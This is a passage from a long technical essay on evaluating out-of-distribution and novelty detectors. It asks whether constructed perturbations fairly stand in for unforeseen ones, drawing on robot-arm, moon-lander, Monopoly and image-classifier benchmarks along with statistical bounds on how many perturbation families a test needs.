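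The true positive rates somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because they appear to count every critical event, including those that stopping the arm could not have prevented. With the moving box, even a perfect detector could reach only 27 of 68, or 40%, so the sequence detector's 22 is quite good. Of the 151 preventable events across the five environments, PEDM gave timely warning of 122 (81%), the sequence detector of 108 (72%) and the nearest-state detector of 90 (60%).

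*OOD-RL-Bench*, a later benchmark that used a simulated moon lander, also found that a detector can rank well but raise alarms late. PEDM had the highest average AUROC of eight detectors (0.874) but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score that any ordinary validation step had reached. A lower threshold would presumably have made it faster but caused more false alarms.

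### What the false positive rates count

In the second evaluation, the false positive rate was 0.85 for the nearest-state detector, 0.84 for the sequence detector and 0.81 for PEDM. The published figures are consistent only if a false positive is an alarm in an altered episode that ended without harm, so these rates do not measure how often the detectors raised alarms in ordinary episodes.

The nearest-state detector's figures show that the false positive rates exclude the 100 ordinary episodes. Its rate for the bigger box was 1.00, so if the ordinary episodes had been counted, it must have raised an alarm in all of them. Only 70 heavier-box episodes were harmless, so its rate for the heavier box would then have been at least 100 out of 170, or 59%. The reported rate is 0.40, or 28 of those 70.

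So a detector that correctly flagged every bigger box would get a false positive rate of 100% on the harmless episodes. This is a fair measure of whether an alarm signals danger, though it is not the false alarm rate in the usual sense. It supports the study's conclusion that OOD detection is sensitive to change but poor at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

The paper doesn't report how many ordinary episodes contained an alarm, and the share could be considerable. The threshold applies to single steps, and an episode in this simulator lasts 50 steps by default. If 1% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold independently, about 39% of ordinary episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) contain at least one alarm. The true share is probably lower, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and alarms would cluster. Even so, the weight of the box may have had little to do with the nearest-state detector's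 alarms in 40% of the harmless heavy-box episodes.

### If the study had tested only one change

With the heavier box, PEDM warned of 13 falls in time, against 3 and 4 for the other detectors. If the study had tested only that box, a reader would have concluded that a detector needs a model of how the environment responds, that comparing single states is nearly useless, and that even the best method misses more than half of the dangerous cases.

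If the study had tested only the box near the edge, the simplest detector, the nearest-state detector, would have won. It warned in time of 11 of the 12 falls, and stopping the arm could not have prevented the other one. PEDM warned in time of 9 and the sequence detector of 8. A reader would have concluded that comparing single states is enough and that the problem is close to solved. The second conclusion would have rested on thin evidence, since a lead of two episodes could easily be luck. The nearest-state detector also raised alarms in about 76 of the 88 harmless episodes, compared with 46 for PEDM.

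The paper attributes both results to how the detectors work. An odd position is visible in a single state, whereas extra weight shows only in how the box responds to the arm. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that an average over several changes depends on which changes are included. In a test with only these two changes, the nearest-state detector would do better than PEDM if more than two thirds of the critical events came from boxes near the edge. Four of the five changes in the study alter how the environment responds, which is the kind of change PEDM was built to detect. Including more odd starting positions would have narrowed PEDM's lead.

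Later tests with other changes show the same dependence. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM ranked best on four of nine anomalies, a detector based on summary statistics of recent steps on three, and one based on how common a state is on two. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a weakness in PEDM. They trained policies in environments with random noise, then made each noise value depend on an earlier one without making the noise stronger. PEDM's average AUROC fell to 0.59 when the noise affected what the agent observed and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself. On the severe changes from PEDM's own benchmark, they measured an AUROC of 0.90 or more in nine cases out of ten. They were introducing a rival detector and expected PEDM to fail on the new noise, so their test is no more neutral than the earlier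 one. Still, it shows that a detector can do very well on the changes its developers chose to test and barely beat guessing on changes chosen by other researchers.

The strength of a change matters as well as its kind. The robot-arm study used a single strength for each change and gives no reason for choosing twenty times the weight over, say, three times. When *OOD-RL-Bench* varied the strength of one change to the lander's dynamics, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 at the weakest setting to 0.93 at the strongest. For their 2023 tests, Haider and colleagues picked strengths that visibly affected the policy without ruining it, so that the anomalies would not be trivial to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured how much each change altered the data and fixed five levels before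 scoring any detector. This prevents testers from adjusting strengths to suit a detector, though they still have to choose the kinds of change. PEDM averaged 0.917 over six environments in these tests, behind the paper's own new detector at 0.958.

### Do the authors' reasons justify the stand-ins?

Haider and colleagues treat the five changes as "exemplary unknown unknowns" because the training did not include them and because, they argue, testing on true unknown unknowns is impossible.

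Almost any change is absent from training, even a box one per cent heavier. In 2023, Haider and colleagues made changes of about that size in other simulated environments. The policies earned almost the same reward as before, and PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues considered these scores acceptable because the changes had so little effect. The fact that a case is new to the agent is no reason to think it resembles the changes nobody has foreseen, as a fair stand-in would need to.

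The impossibility of a true test does not make a heavy box representative of real surprises, just as a ban on trying a new drug on people does not make the mice used instead any more like people.

The examples are enough for the study's main purpose, which was to illustrate how the choice of detector, the definition of "unknown" and the scoring method affect each other. One sphere is enough to show that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.97 and still warn too late. But the examples would not support the claim that PEDM gives timely warning of 65% of harmful surprises, because that figure is an equally weighted average over five changes that the authors picked. They do not make this claim, but a reader who took "unknown unknowns" literally might.

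### Designing for the unknowns one expects

The authors advise building detectors for the types of unknown one expects, which is in tension with their use of stand-ins. A designer who followed this advice for the robot arm might well list heavier objects and choose PEDM. The heavier box would then be a described hazard with a detector chosen to match it, so it could hardly stand in for something unforeseen. The better designers follow the advice, the fewer obvious changes remain to serve as stand-ins.

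The advice may still be good engineering, and the study's results give some idea of how much it would help. A designer who knew in advance which of the five changes would occur, and used the best detector for each, would have had timely warning of 126 falls, compared with 122 for PEDM alone. But a designer who expected only misplaced boxes, and so chose the nearest-state detector over PEDM, would have gained two timely warnings near the edge of the table and lost 34 in the other four environments.

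## When is a constructed perturbation a fair stand-in for an unforeseen one?

Testers use constructed perturbations to estimate how a detector will do on changes that nobody has described. Researchers defend this use on four grounds. Separation means the perturbation played no part in training the system, tuning the detector or setting its threshold. Coverage means the test includes changes at every place where one could enter, such as observations, actions, physics and timing. Blind selection means the testers chose the perturbations before they scored any detector. Severity means the perturbations are as hard as those the system will meet in use. Each ground guards against a different mistake, but only if some further fact is true.

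### Keeping the test out of the detector

Haider and colleagues defended their five changes to the robot arm's environment by appealing to separation, which guards against a detector that has merely learned to recognise the test outliers. Separation works fully only if knowledge of the perturbation has not influenced the detector in any way, including through the designers' choice of what it should measure.

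The correlated noise that Nasvytis and colleagues used against PEDM shows how hard that is to guarantee. They chose it because real faults persist. A smudge on a robot's camera lens, for example, causes a similar error in every image. Earlier benchmarks had used errors that were independent from one step to the next, or constant changes such as different gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues also introduced DEXTER, a detector trained only on ordinary data. It computes a large set of statistics over the last ten steps and scores how easily random splits of the data isolate them from the statistics of ordinary steps. In 18 tests with noisy observations, DEXTER's AUROC averaged 0.83, against 0.59 for PEDM.

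However, DEXTER takes its statistics from a general-purpose software library, and they include the property the test changed, autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted a varied set of statistics rather than ones suited to a particular anomaly, and nobody wrote the library for their test. Even with the test data kept apart, though, DEXTER had the advantage of measuring the property that changed, so 0.83 probably overstates how well it would do on a change its designers had not anticipated.

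Publishing a test's perturbations further weakens the separation between designing the test and designing the detector. *DEEDEE* (2025) scores a newer detector on the perturbations of Nasvytis and colleagues and on older ones from the 2023 paper that introduced PEDM, so the detector's designers could read beforehand what the test would contain.

SAIL-ON, the US defence research programme on novelty, separates the teams that build agents from those that test them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes its Monopoly simulator. One team writes the novelties, such as a game with five dice instead of two, and outside teams build agents that must notice the change and adapt within a few games. The evaluators keep their novelty generator secret, which they think makes the test the closest proxy for novelty in the open world. However,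 they publish an example generator and occasionally release a few used novelties to help the teams prepare for the next round, so some information still gets out. Like any test by outsiders, this one covers only the novelties the evaluators thought of.

### Covering every place where a change can enter

No one can list every possible change, but it might be possible to list every place where a change can enter. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what an agent observes but not the environment, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds. A faulty camera is sensory and a change in gravity is semantic. For SAIL-ON, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels at which novelty can arise: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. With easy, medium and hard versions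 of each, testers have 24 categories to cover. *NovPhy* uses the SAIL-ON hierarchy to spread its novelties over a large space, but notes that developers cannot anticipate every situation.

Testing a detector on changes at each listed place supports a claim about unforeseen changes if the list is complete and if a detector that catches one change at a given place also catches the others there. Careful definitions can make the list complete. For example, any change that reaches the agent must alter either what it observes or how its environment responds, so a list of those two places covers every such change.

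The second condition fails in *OOD-RL-Bench*, whose nine kinds of change cover sensors, timing, actions, physics and shifts in the overall distribution. The benchmark tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. It compared the score at each step after a change with the score at the same step of an unaltered run, so that scores that simply rise during an episode don't count as detection. With this control, one detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The best detector reached 0.999 when the change was random noise in the sensor readings, but the best reached only 0.697 when the readings arrived several steps late. Both changes affect observations, but a late reading looks normal by itself because it is a real reading from a moment earlier.

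Changes to the physics produced the same contrast. The best AUROC was 0.927 when every movement of the lander was larger than it should have been, and 0.636 when this happened only while the main engine fired. A tester who picked one change for the sensors and one for the physics could have reported 0.999 and 0.927, or 0.697 and 0.636, and claimed the same coverage either way.

Earlier tests missed correlated noise for a similar reason. They included altered observations and altered physics, but not dependence over time, which can occur in both. Nasvytis and colleagues in turn did not test noise that is correlated across sensors, and Mittag and colleagues did not test several faults at once. A finer grid would include these cases, but someone has to think of each new dimension before adding it. Broad coverage is therefore a good reason to prefer a test, but only weak evidence that the test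 is complete.

### Choosing perturbations without looking at detectors

Testers who see detector scores first can pick perturbations that make a particular detector look good or bad. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues screened their perturbations before running any detector. They paired the nine perturbations from *OOD-RL-Bench* with six simulated environments: the moon lander, a swinging two-part arm, three walking or running robots, and a simple video game. This gave them 54 pairs to screen.

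1. They ran a trained pilot policy from twenty starting points at many strengths of the change, and measured how far it altered the data, for example how much the readings differed from those of an unaltered run.
2. They fitted a curve that can only rise or stay level, and looked for five strengths with about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect.
3. They excluded a pair if the effect clearly shrank as the setting rose, if they could not find five distinct levels, or if the simulation became numerically unstable. They also excluded a change tied to one action if that action was too rare or too common.

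Of the 54 pairs, 39 passed. Mittag and colleagues used only the four changes that passed in all six environments for the main comparison, which makes 24 pairs, and reported the other 15 passing pairs separately. They had first required at least six changes, but could not meet that requirement and lowered the minimum to four. They did so before scoring any detector and did not change the decisions on individual pairs, so the results could not have influenced the relaxed rule.

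The table sets the outcome of the screening beside the earlier scores on the moon lander from *OOD-RL-Bench*.

| Change | What happens | Best AUROC of eight detectors | Environments passed, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading gains a random error | 0.999 | 6 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 | 6 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | 6 |
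| Stuck actuator | An engine command repeats | 0.919 | 6 |
| Correlation break | Some readings change places in time | 0.999 | 5 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is too large | 0.927 | 3 |
| Gradual drift | Movements slowly become too large | 0.869 | 3 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 2 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements change only with one action | 0.636 | 2 |

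The screening did not use a detector, yet it mostly removed changes that are hard to detect. On the moon lander, the best AUROC averages 0.98 for the four changes in the common set and 0.83 for the other five. The two hardest changes each failed the screening in four environments. In the three walking and running robots, all three changes to the physics failed, so the study does not test altered physics in half of the environments, even in the results it reports separately.

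This probably happens because the screening and the detectors use the same recorded data. The screening keeps a change if its effect on that data grows steadily with its strength. A change with a clear, orderly effect will therefore tend both to pass the screening and to set off an alarm. Observation delay failed the screening in the swinging arm and the three robots because its effect shrank at higher settings. Presumably this is because these bodies move in cycles, so a longer delay can bring a reading closer to the current one.

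The scores outside the common set are consistent with this. The paper's new detector averaged 0.958 on the four common changes, but about 0.68 on delayed observations in the moon lander and the video game. No detector exceeded 0.65 on the action-conditioned change in the swinging arm. The comparison between detectors is still fair in that all of them faced the same changes, but 0.958 is probably too high as an estimate of how well the new detector would score on an unforeseen change.

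Blind selection makes a test representative only if the rule for choosing perturbations is unrelated to how detectable they are. Not knowing the scores does not ensure this. In this case the selection was also not fully blind, because the same three researchers had already published the moon-lander scores for all nine changes, although their screening rules did not use them. They warn that later detectors could overfit the public set of anomalies and recommend testing on anomaly families that the designers have not seen.

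### Matching the severity of real changes

A perturbation's severity can mean how much harm it does, which matters to users, or how much it alters the data, which the detector responds to. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measured both for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Perturbations that reduced the robot's success rate more were generally easier to detect, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Exceptions included mild image noise, which raised one detector's scores without any observed loss of success.

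Nasvytis and colleagues defined severity by harm, calling noise light, medium or strong if it cut the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. These levels don't depend on any detector, and they are meaningful to a user. But they describe the uncorrelated noise each agent trained with. The anomaly changed the pattern of the noise but not its strength, so "strong" describes how noisy the environment already was and doesn't directly measure the damage the anomaly did.

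Mittag and colleagues acknowledge a different limit of their five levels. Each level is relative to the largest effect of that type of change, as measured with one pilot policy, so the top levels of sensor noise and of a stuck actuator may not be equally harmful or visible.

Human judgements of difficulty also do not establish whether a constructed perturbation is a fair stand-in. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent SAIL-ON evaluator's scores for one Monopoly agent. When the novelty was a new class of object, the agent won 71% of its games in the easy cases and 29% in the hard ones, but its detection accuracy was slightly higher in the hard cases, at 48% compared with 40%.

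The strength of a perturbation can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Nasvytis and colleagues also compared DEXTER with PEDM on five older kinds of change in two environments, using a minor and a severe version of each change. DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of the ten minor cases, and PEDM in nine of the ten severe ones. In nine of the ten pairs, DEXTER did worse on the severe version than on the minor one. A tester therefore cannot assume that a detector that catches a small change will catch a large one of the same kind.

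Testers can't match the severity of changes that nobody has described, but they can look for the weakest strength at which each known kind of change does harm, and test at that strength and at several greater ones. Doing so would largely settle the objection about strength for the kinds they test.

### The family as the unit of sampling

Constructed perturbations are fair stand-ins for unforeseen ones if all perturbation families, constructed or unforeseen, are independent draws from one distribution. The average miss rate over the tested families is then an unbiased estimate of the expected miss rate on the next family. If the detector trains on sample outliers, the tester leaves out one family at a time, trains on the others, and averages the miss rates on the families left out.

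*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) holds out each of seven families of attacks on AI agents in turn, from both the training data and the examples shown to language models, and calls the result "the deployment-relevant number". That description is correct if future attacks come from the same distribution as the seven families. Otherwise, the number measures only transfer among those seven.

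Under this condition the sample size is the number of families. Let *n* be the number of families and *k* the number of cases in each. Let *s*² be the variance of the detector's true miss rate from family to family, and let *w* be the average of *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the miss rate within a family. If the cases within a family are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

*s*²/*n* + *w*/(*nk*).

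Adding cases to each family shrinks only the second term. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the cases in half of all families and 90% in the other half, so that *s* is 40 percentage points and *w* is 0.09. With five families, the standard error is about 18 points whether each family has 100 cases or 10,000. If the tester instead spreads the original 500 cases evenly over fifty families, it falls to about 6 points. The 500 altered episodes in the robot-arm study come from only five families, so for this purpose they count as a sample of five.

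Families can differ as much in practice as they do in this example. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four models that look for attacks in network traffic, leaving each of six attack families out of training in turn. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless traffic, one model caught 22.8% of unseen attacks on average. For several families, though, detection was close to all or nothing from one training run to the next. That model caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. An average over six such families could change a lot if one family were replaced.

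Published error margins usually leave out the variation that comes from the choice of perturbations. Mittag and colleagues give a 95% interval of only 0.953 to 0.963 for their result of 0.958. They computed it by resampling the ten policies trained in each environment rather than individual episodes, because episodes from one policy share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to its data, and so are not independent. But the policies' results are not independent either, since every policy faced the same four perturbations. The interval therefore shows how much the result might vary with new policies and the same four perturbations, but not what would happen with a fifth.

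### How many families would be enough?

The calculation is simplest if each family counts as either caught or missed. A tester might call a family caught if the detector flags at least 90% of its cases. Let *q* be the chance that the detector misses the next family. The chance that it catches *n* independent families in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which such an unbroken run would happen only one time in twenty:

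(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five families, *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. A detector that misses nearly half of all families would still catch all five in one test out of twenty. To lower the bound to 5%, the tester needs 59 families without a miss. The table gives the bound for several test sizes when the detector catches every family.

| Families, all caught | A test of this size | Upper bound on missing the next |
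|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common set of Mittag and colleagues | 53% |
| 5 | Robot-arm study | 45% |
| 9 | *OOD-RL-Bench* | 28% |
| 15 | Corruptions in ImageNet-C | 18% |
| 50 | Monopoly novelties of Kejriwal and Thomas | 6% |
| 59 | – | 5% |

If the detector misses one family out of five, the bound rises to about 66%. With one miss allowed, a tester needs 93 families to bring the bound down to 5%.

These figures also depend on what counts as a separate family. *OOD-RL-Bench* groups its nine changes into seven families because three of them are variants of scaled dynamics, and this raises the bound from 28% to 35%. Kejriwal and Thomas have about 45 to 50 novelties, but these fall into three categories. If a detector tended to catch or miss a whole category together, the effective sample would be closer to three, for which the bound is 63%. A tester could easily reach 59 by trying 59 different box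 weights, but this would add almost nothing to a test of one heavy box.

Families with different names can also be related. In the study of network attacks, DDoS, in which many computers flood a target with traffic, was the only family that all four models caught when it was left out of the training data. This is probably because the training data still contained DoS attacks, which flood a target from a single source and produce similar traffic statistics. Such a success is poor evidence that a model would catch an attack with no close relative in the training data.

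### Where does the next family come from?

All of these bounds assume that tested and future perturbation families come from the same distribution, but there is little reason to believe they do. The tested families are limited to those that somebody thought of and a simulator could run. In the work of Mittag and colleagues, the researchers also had to be able to grade them in five steps. Future families will come from worn bearings, software updates, unusual weather and anything else that affects the system.

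For unknown unknowns there is a more specific reason for doubt. Described and undescribed families would be comparable only if the ease of thinking of a change had nothing to do with the ease of detecting it. Observation delay suggests how a link could arise, since a change that leaves every single reading looking normal may be hard for a person to imagine as well as hard for a detector to catch. (Someone did imagine that one, of course.)

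Test results cannot show whether future families will resemble the tested ones, because the results include no future families. Suppose a detector has caught all 59 families it was tested on. If future families resemble those 59, the detector will probably miss no more than one in twenty. If most future families are as inconspicuous as delayed readings, it will miss most of them. The test results would be the same in either case. A tester could split the 59 families in half and check whether results on one half predict results on the other, but this would show only that the tested families resemble one another.

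Evidence on whether a constructed perturbation is a fair stand-in for an unforeseen one has to come from outside the test. There is a little such evidence for PEDM, whose good results on its original benchmark mostly did not carry over to the correlated noise used by Nasvytis and colleagues. But they expected PEDM to fail on that noise, so the result does not show how often a detector would fail on a new family of perturbations.

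Testers can also make the assumption closer to true by drawing families at random from a record of real events, such as a robot fleet's maintenance log, instead of inventing them. The bound of 5% after 59 families would then apply to the kinds of faults the log records, in machines and conditions like those of the fleet. The log would not include faults that nobody noticed, which are the faults for which a detector is most needed.

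## Do results on chosen outliers carry over to others?

Researchers can check whether a detector's results on one set of known outliers predict its results on another, but not whether they predict how it will do on faults missing from every record. They have run such checks mostly with image classifiers, for which many public datasets exist. A good result on one set often does not carry over to another, and which detector does best depends on the outliers, the ordinary data and the underlying model.

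### Tuning on one set and scoring on another

OD-test, a three-dataset test by Shafaei and colleagues, was an early check of this kind. It uses one set of outliers to choose a detector's threshold and other settings, and a different set to score the detector. Half the scoring images are ordinary and half are outliers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the usual test with two datasets, the tuning outliers and the test outliers come from the same source. Shafaei and colleagues had 46 such dataset pairs. They formed 308 triplets by adding a third dataset, and ran each method on every triplet.

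The simplest method trains a network to tell ordinary images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. If the network still correctly classified nearly all the ordinary images, it detected only about 36% of the new outliers. It had learned how two particular datasets differ, and most of what it learned did not help it detect outliers from another.

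Methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers generally lost the most. ODIN, the refinement of the highest-probability score, has few settings to fit and did best, but its average was still below 80%. Image size also mattered. Comparing raw pixels with the nearest training images worked about as well as any other method on small pictures of digits and clothes, but was close to guessing on larger photographs.

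Newer detectors would probably score higher, so the exact figures are dated. The 308 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reuse nine outlier sets (seven image collections and two kinds of random noise). By the earlier calculation for perturbation families, a detector that caught all nine could still miss up to 28% of further sets drawn in the same way.

### Training on auxiliary outliers

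If one set of tuning outliers is too narrow, developers can try a very broad one. In 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which trains a detector on a large and varied collection of auxiliary outliers. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) explain in *AP-OOD* that developers use the auxiliary collection as a stand-in because they can rarely find training outliers that fully represent those the system will meet. Developers hope the variety will stop the detector from learning the quirks of any one set.

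Outlier exposure raises the same question as a test does, because someone still has to choose the auxiliary collection. It also makes testing harder, because a broader collection should help more in use but is more likely to contain cases like the test outliers. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, took auxiliary text from C4, a huge collection of web pages, and tested on news articles and Reddit posts, among other things. C4 probably contains pages much like both. A good score after such training may partly show that the detector recognises the kind of material it was trained on.

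For some uses, no broad collection of outliers exists. A factory can make many recordings of a working machine but few of breakdowns, which are rare. Hofmann and colleagues therefore designed AP-OOD, a detector for language models, to work with any number of auxiliary outliers, including none. Language models represent each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. Earlier detectors averaged these lists over a whole text, which can hide what is unusual about it. For example, a text with the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as one with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). AP-OOD instead learns which parts of a text to give more weight.

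Without auxiliary outliers, AP-OOD missed an average of 5% of outliers for a model that summarises BBC news, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. The threshold let 95% of ordinary texts pass. AP-OOD missed none of the Reddit posts but 13% of the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are closer to the training material. For a model that translates English into French, the better version of AP-OOD missed 70% of outliers on average, ranging from 26% for texts about information technology to 94% for one set of news texts.

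Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary outliers determine the detector's decision boundary, which may be in the wrong place for outliers encountered later. They also say it is unclear how well results on specific datasets indicate a general ability to detect outliers, since "a large portion of plausible OOD inputs remains untested". Their own results support this caution, because nobody could have predicted the translation results from the summarisation results alone, even though the method was the same.

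### Test outliers that are not outliers

Test sets can also have the opposite fault, with supposed outliers that belong to classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each outlier set commonly used with ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of those classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

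| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the labels overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the label doesn't overlap, but the image still shows an ImageNet class, as when a photograph of a table knife includes a plate or a "striped" texture is a picture of a zebra.

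Such contamination makes good detectors look bad. Suppose a perfect detector passes 95% of images that show an ImageNet class and flags everything else. In Places, 59.5% of the supposed outliers show an ImageNet class, so the detector's measured miss rate would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained an ImageNet object.

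Contamination can also favour a weaker model over a stronger one. One supposed outlier shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and poles are an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the pole and was confident, which the test counted as a miss. A weaker network recognised nothing, and the test counted its low confidence as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from four popular sets, the miss rate on every set fell more for a distance-based detector than for the highest-probability score, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two.

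They then built a clean set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They chose the classes for variety and difficulty rather than at random because, as they point out, there is no way to draw a random sample of the inputs a system might receive in use.

Even on clean images, a detector's average performance does little to predict its performance on a particular class. The detector with the best average on NINCO missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. It did well on some other classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each class so that users can look up the kinds of outlier that matter to them.

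They also added 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which any good detector should catch and which a broken camera could easily produce. Many detectors failed. One that measures distance inside a network called ConvNeXt had a good average on NINCO but failed to flag every black, white and grey image. Three of the detectors that did well on photographs each failed more than one of these simple tests on at least 21 of 26 models. Success on difficult outliers therefore does not guarantee success on outliers that look easy to a person, and a tester who uses only hard cases may miss a serious fault.

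### Artificial corruptions and natural changes

A program can easily apply perturbations such as blur and noise, so it matters whether results on them carry over to changes that arise naturally. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this for a related task, predicting how accurate a classifier will be on new data without knowing the right answers. The tasks are related because many of the prediction methods use the same signals as outlier detectors, such as the classifier's confidence.

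One method predicts a model's accuracy on new images roughly as follows. If the model is right on 90% of labelled validation images, the method finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 70% of the new images, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models in all. For each dataset, they compared the method's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy, and called a method effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7.

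They conclude that current methods mostly work on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers usually tested, but generally fail on natural changes. The detailed results are more mixed.

| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Artificial corruption | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 2 |
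| NICO++ | Natural backgrounds | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera angles | 5 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0 |
| TerraInc | Location of wildlife cameras | 0 |
| CelebA | Sex of people with blond hair | 0 |

On the four corruption datasets, 60% of the combinations of method and dataset were effective, compared with 32% on the other 25 datasets. But methods did not always do better on artificial data than on natural data. Nine were effective on natural backgrounds, and only two were effective on the corruptions of small ImageNet pictures.

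The kind of change seems to matter more than whether a program made it. In CelebA, the models learned to judge hair colour, and nearly all the blond people in the training pictures were women. The models therefore tend to confidently label blond men "not blond". A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will be wrong in such cases, and two of the ten methods ranked the models almost exactly backwards. These are confident errors, like the white dog that a classifier mistakes for a cat, and blurring the pictures would not reveal them.

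Predicting accuracy is a different task from detecting outliers, so a detector might do well on data where these methods fail. Still, the study shows how a field can come to trust its methods because of the datasets it usually tests on.

### Why does the best detector change?

The best detector on one benchmark may not be the best elsewhere, so a user who cannot predict a detector's miss rate may not be able to rely on its rank either. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, RankFeat had an AUROC of 0.76 for far outliers when the ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, but 0.38, worse than guessing, when they came from a 200-class version of ImageNet. Theorists have also proved that no detector can suit every outlier, so some changes in the ranking were to be expected. Recent studies have looked for the causes of these changes.

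Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on two types of network and four collections of ordinary images. They used a separate model to measure how far each outlier set was from the ordinary images, and sorted the sets into near, middle and far. This grouping does not depend on the detectors' scores, so the result is not true by definition.

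On a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small local patterns, detectors based on the logits did best for near outliers, while detectors that compare positions inside the network did better for the middle and far groups. On a vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another, the best detectors were mostly those that approximate the network's internal numbers with a few main patterns and measure the error. So a ranking from one type of network would have been a poor guide to the ranking on the other.

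Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict the best detectors for a model without using any outliers from that model. They measured how tightly each training class clusters inside the network and how evenly the classes are spaced. They used results from one convolutional network to draw up shortlists of detectors for another. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector.

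That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a shortlist held about eight of the 22 detectors and only the best one counted, though a user would not know which one that was. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% for near and middle outliers and 65% for far ones. The gain also depended on the two networks being closely related. For vision transformers and for a group of 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

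That study varied both the type of network and the training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) varied only the training method. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, all trained with ImageNet-1K as the ordinary data. Their eight outlier sets fell into four groups, from near outliers to artificial images.

The group of outliers accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21%, far more than either the detector or the training method alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, on which all the detectors struggled, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

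Many detectors did best, or nearly so, on the version of ResNet-50 trained in the original way, which is probably the one their designers had used. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large values inside the network. This helps if outliers produce such values under the training method used, but newer training methods, some of which blend pairs of training images, change that pattern. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, was more dependable, with an AUROC on average only 1.7 points lower on the other versions than on the original.

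Detection improved with classifier accuracy among models less accurate than the original, but declined slightly among the more accurate ones. A team that retrains its classifier to make it more accurate may therefore weaken its detector, even if the detector itself is unchanged, and should test the detector again.

Part of the difference between detectors comes from how they score ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The highest-probability score had an AUROC of 0.91 when the classifier had labelled the ordinary images correctly, but 0.68 when it had mislabelled them. GRAM's AUROC was 0.90 in both cases. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared outliers only with correctly classified images, whereas the main results of Krumpl and colleagues include all ordinary images. A detector could therefore rank differently in the two studies even on the same outliers.

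### Changing the ordinary data

The most recent of these studies, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), varied what counts as ordinary. It tested detectors built on vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and can measure how well any image matches any phrase. A user only has to list the names of the ordinary classes, without training a new classifier. The detector then flags images that match none of the names well.

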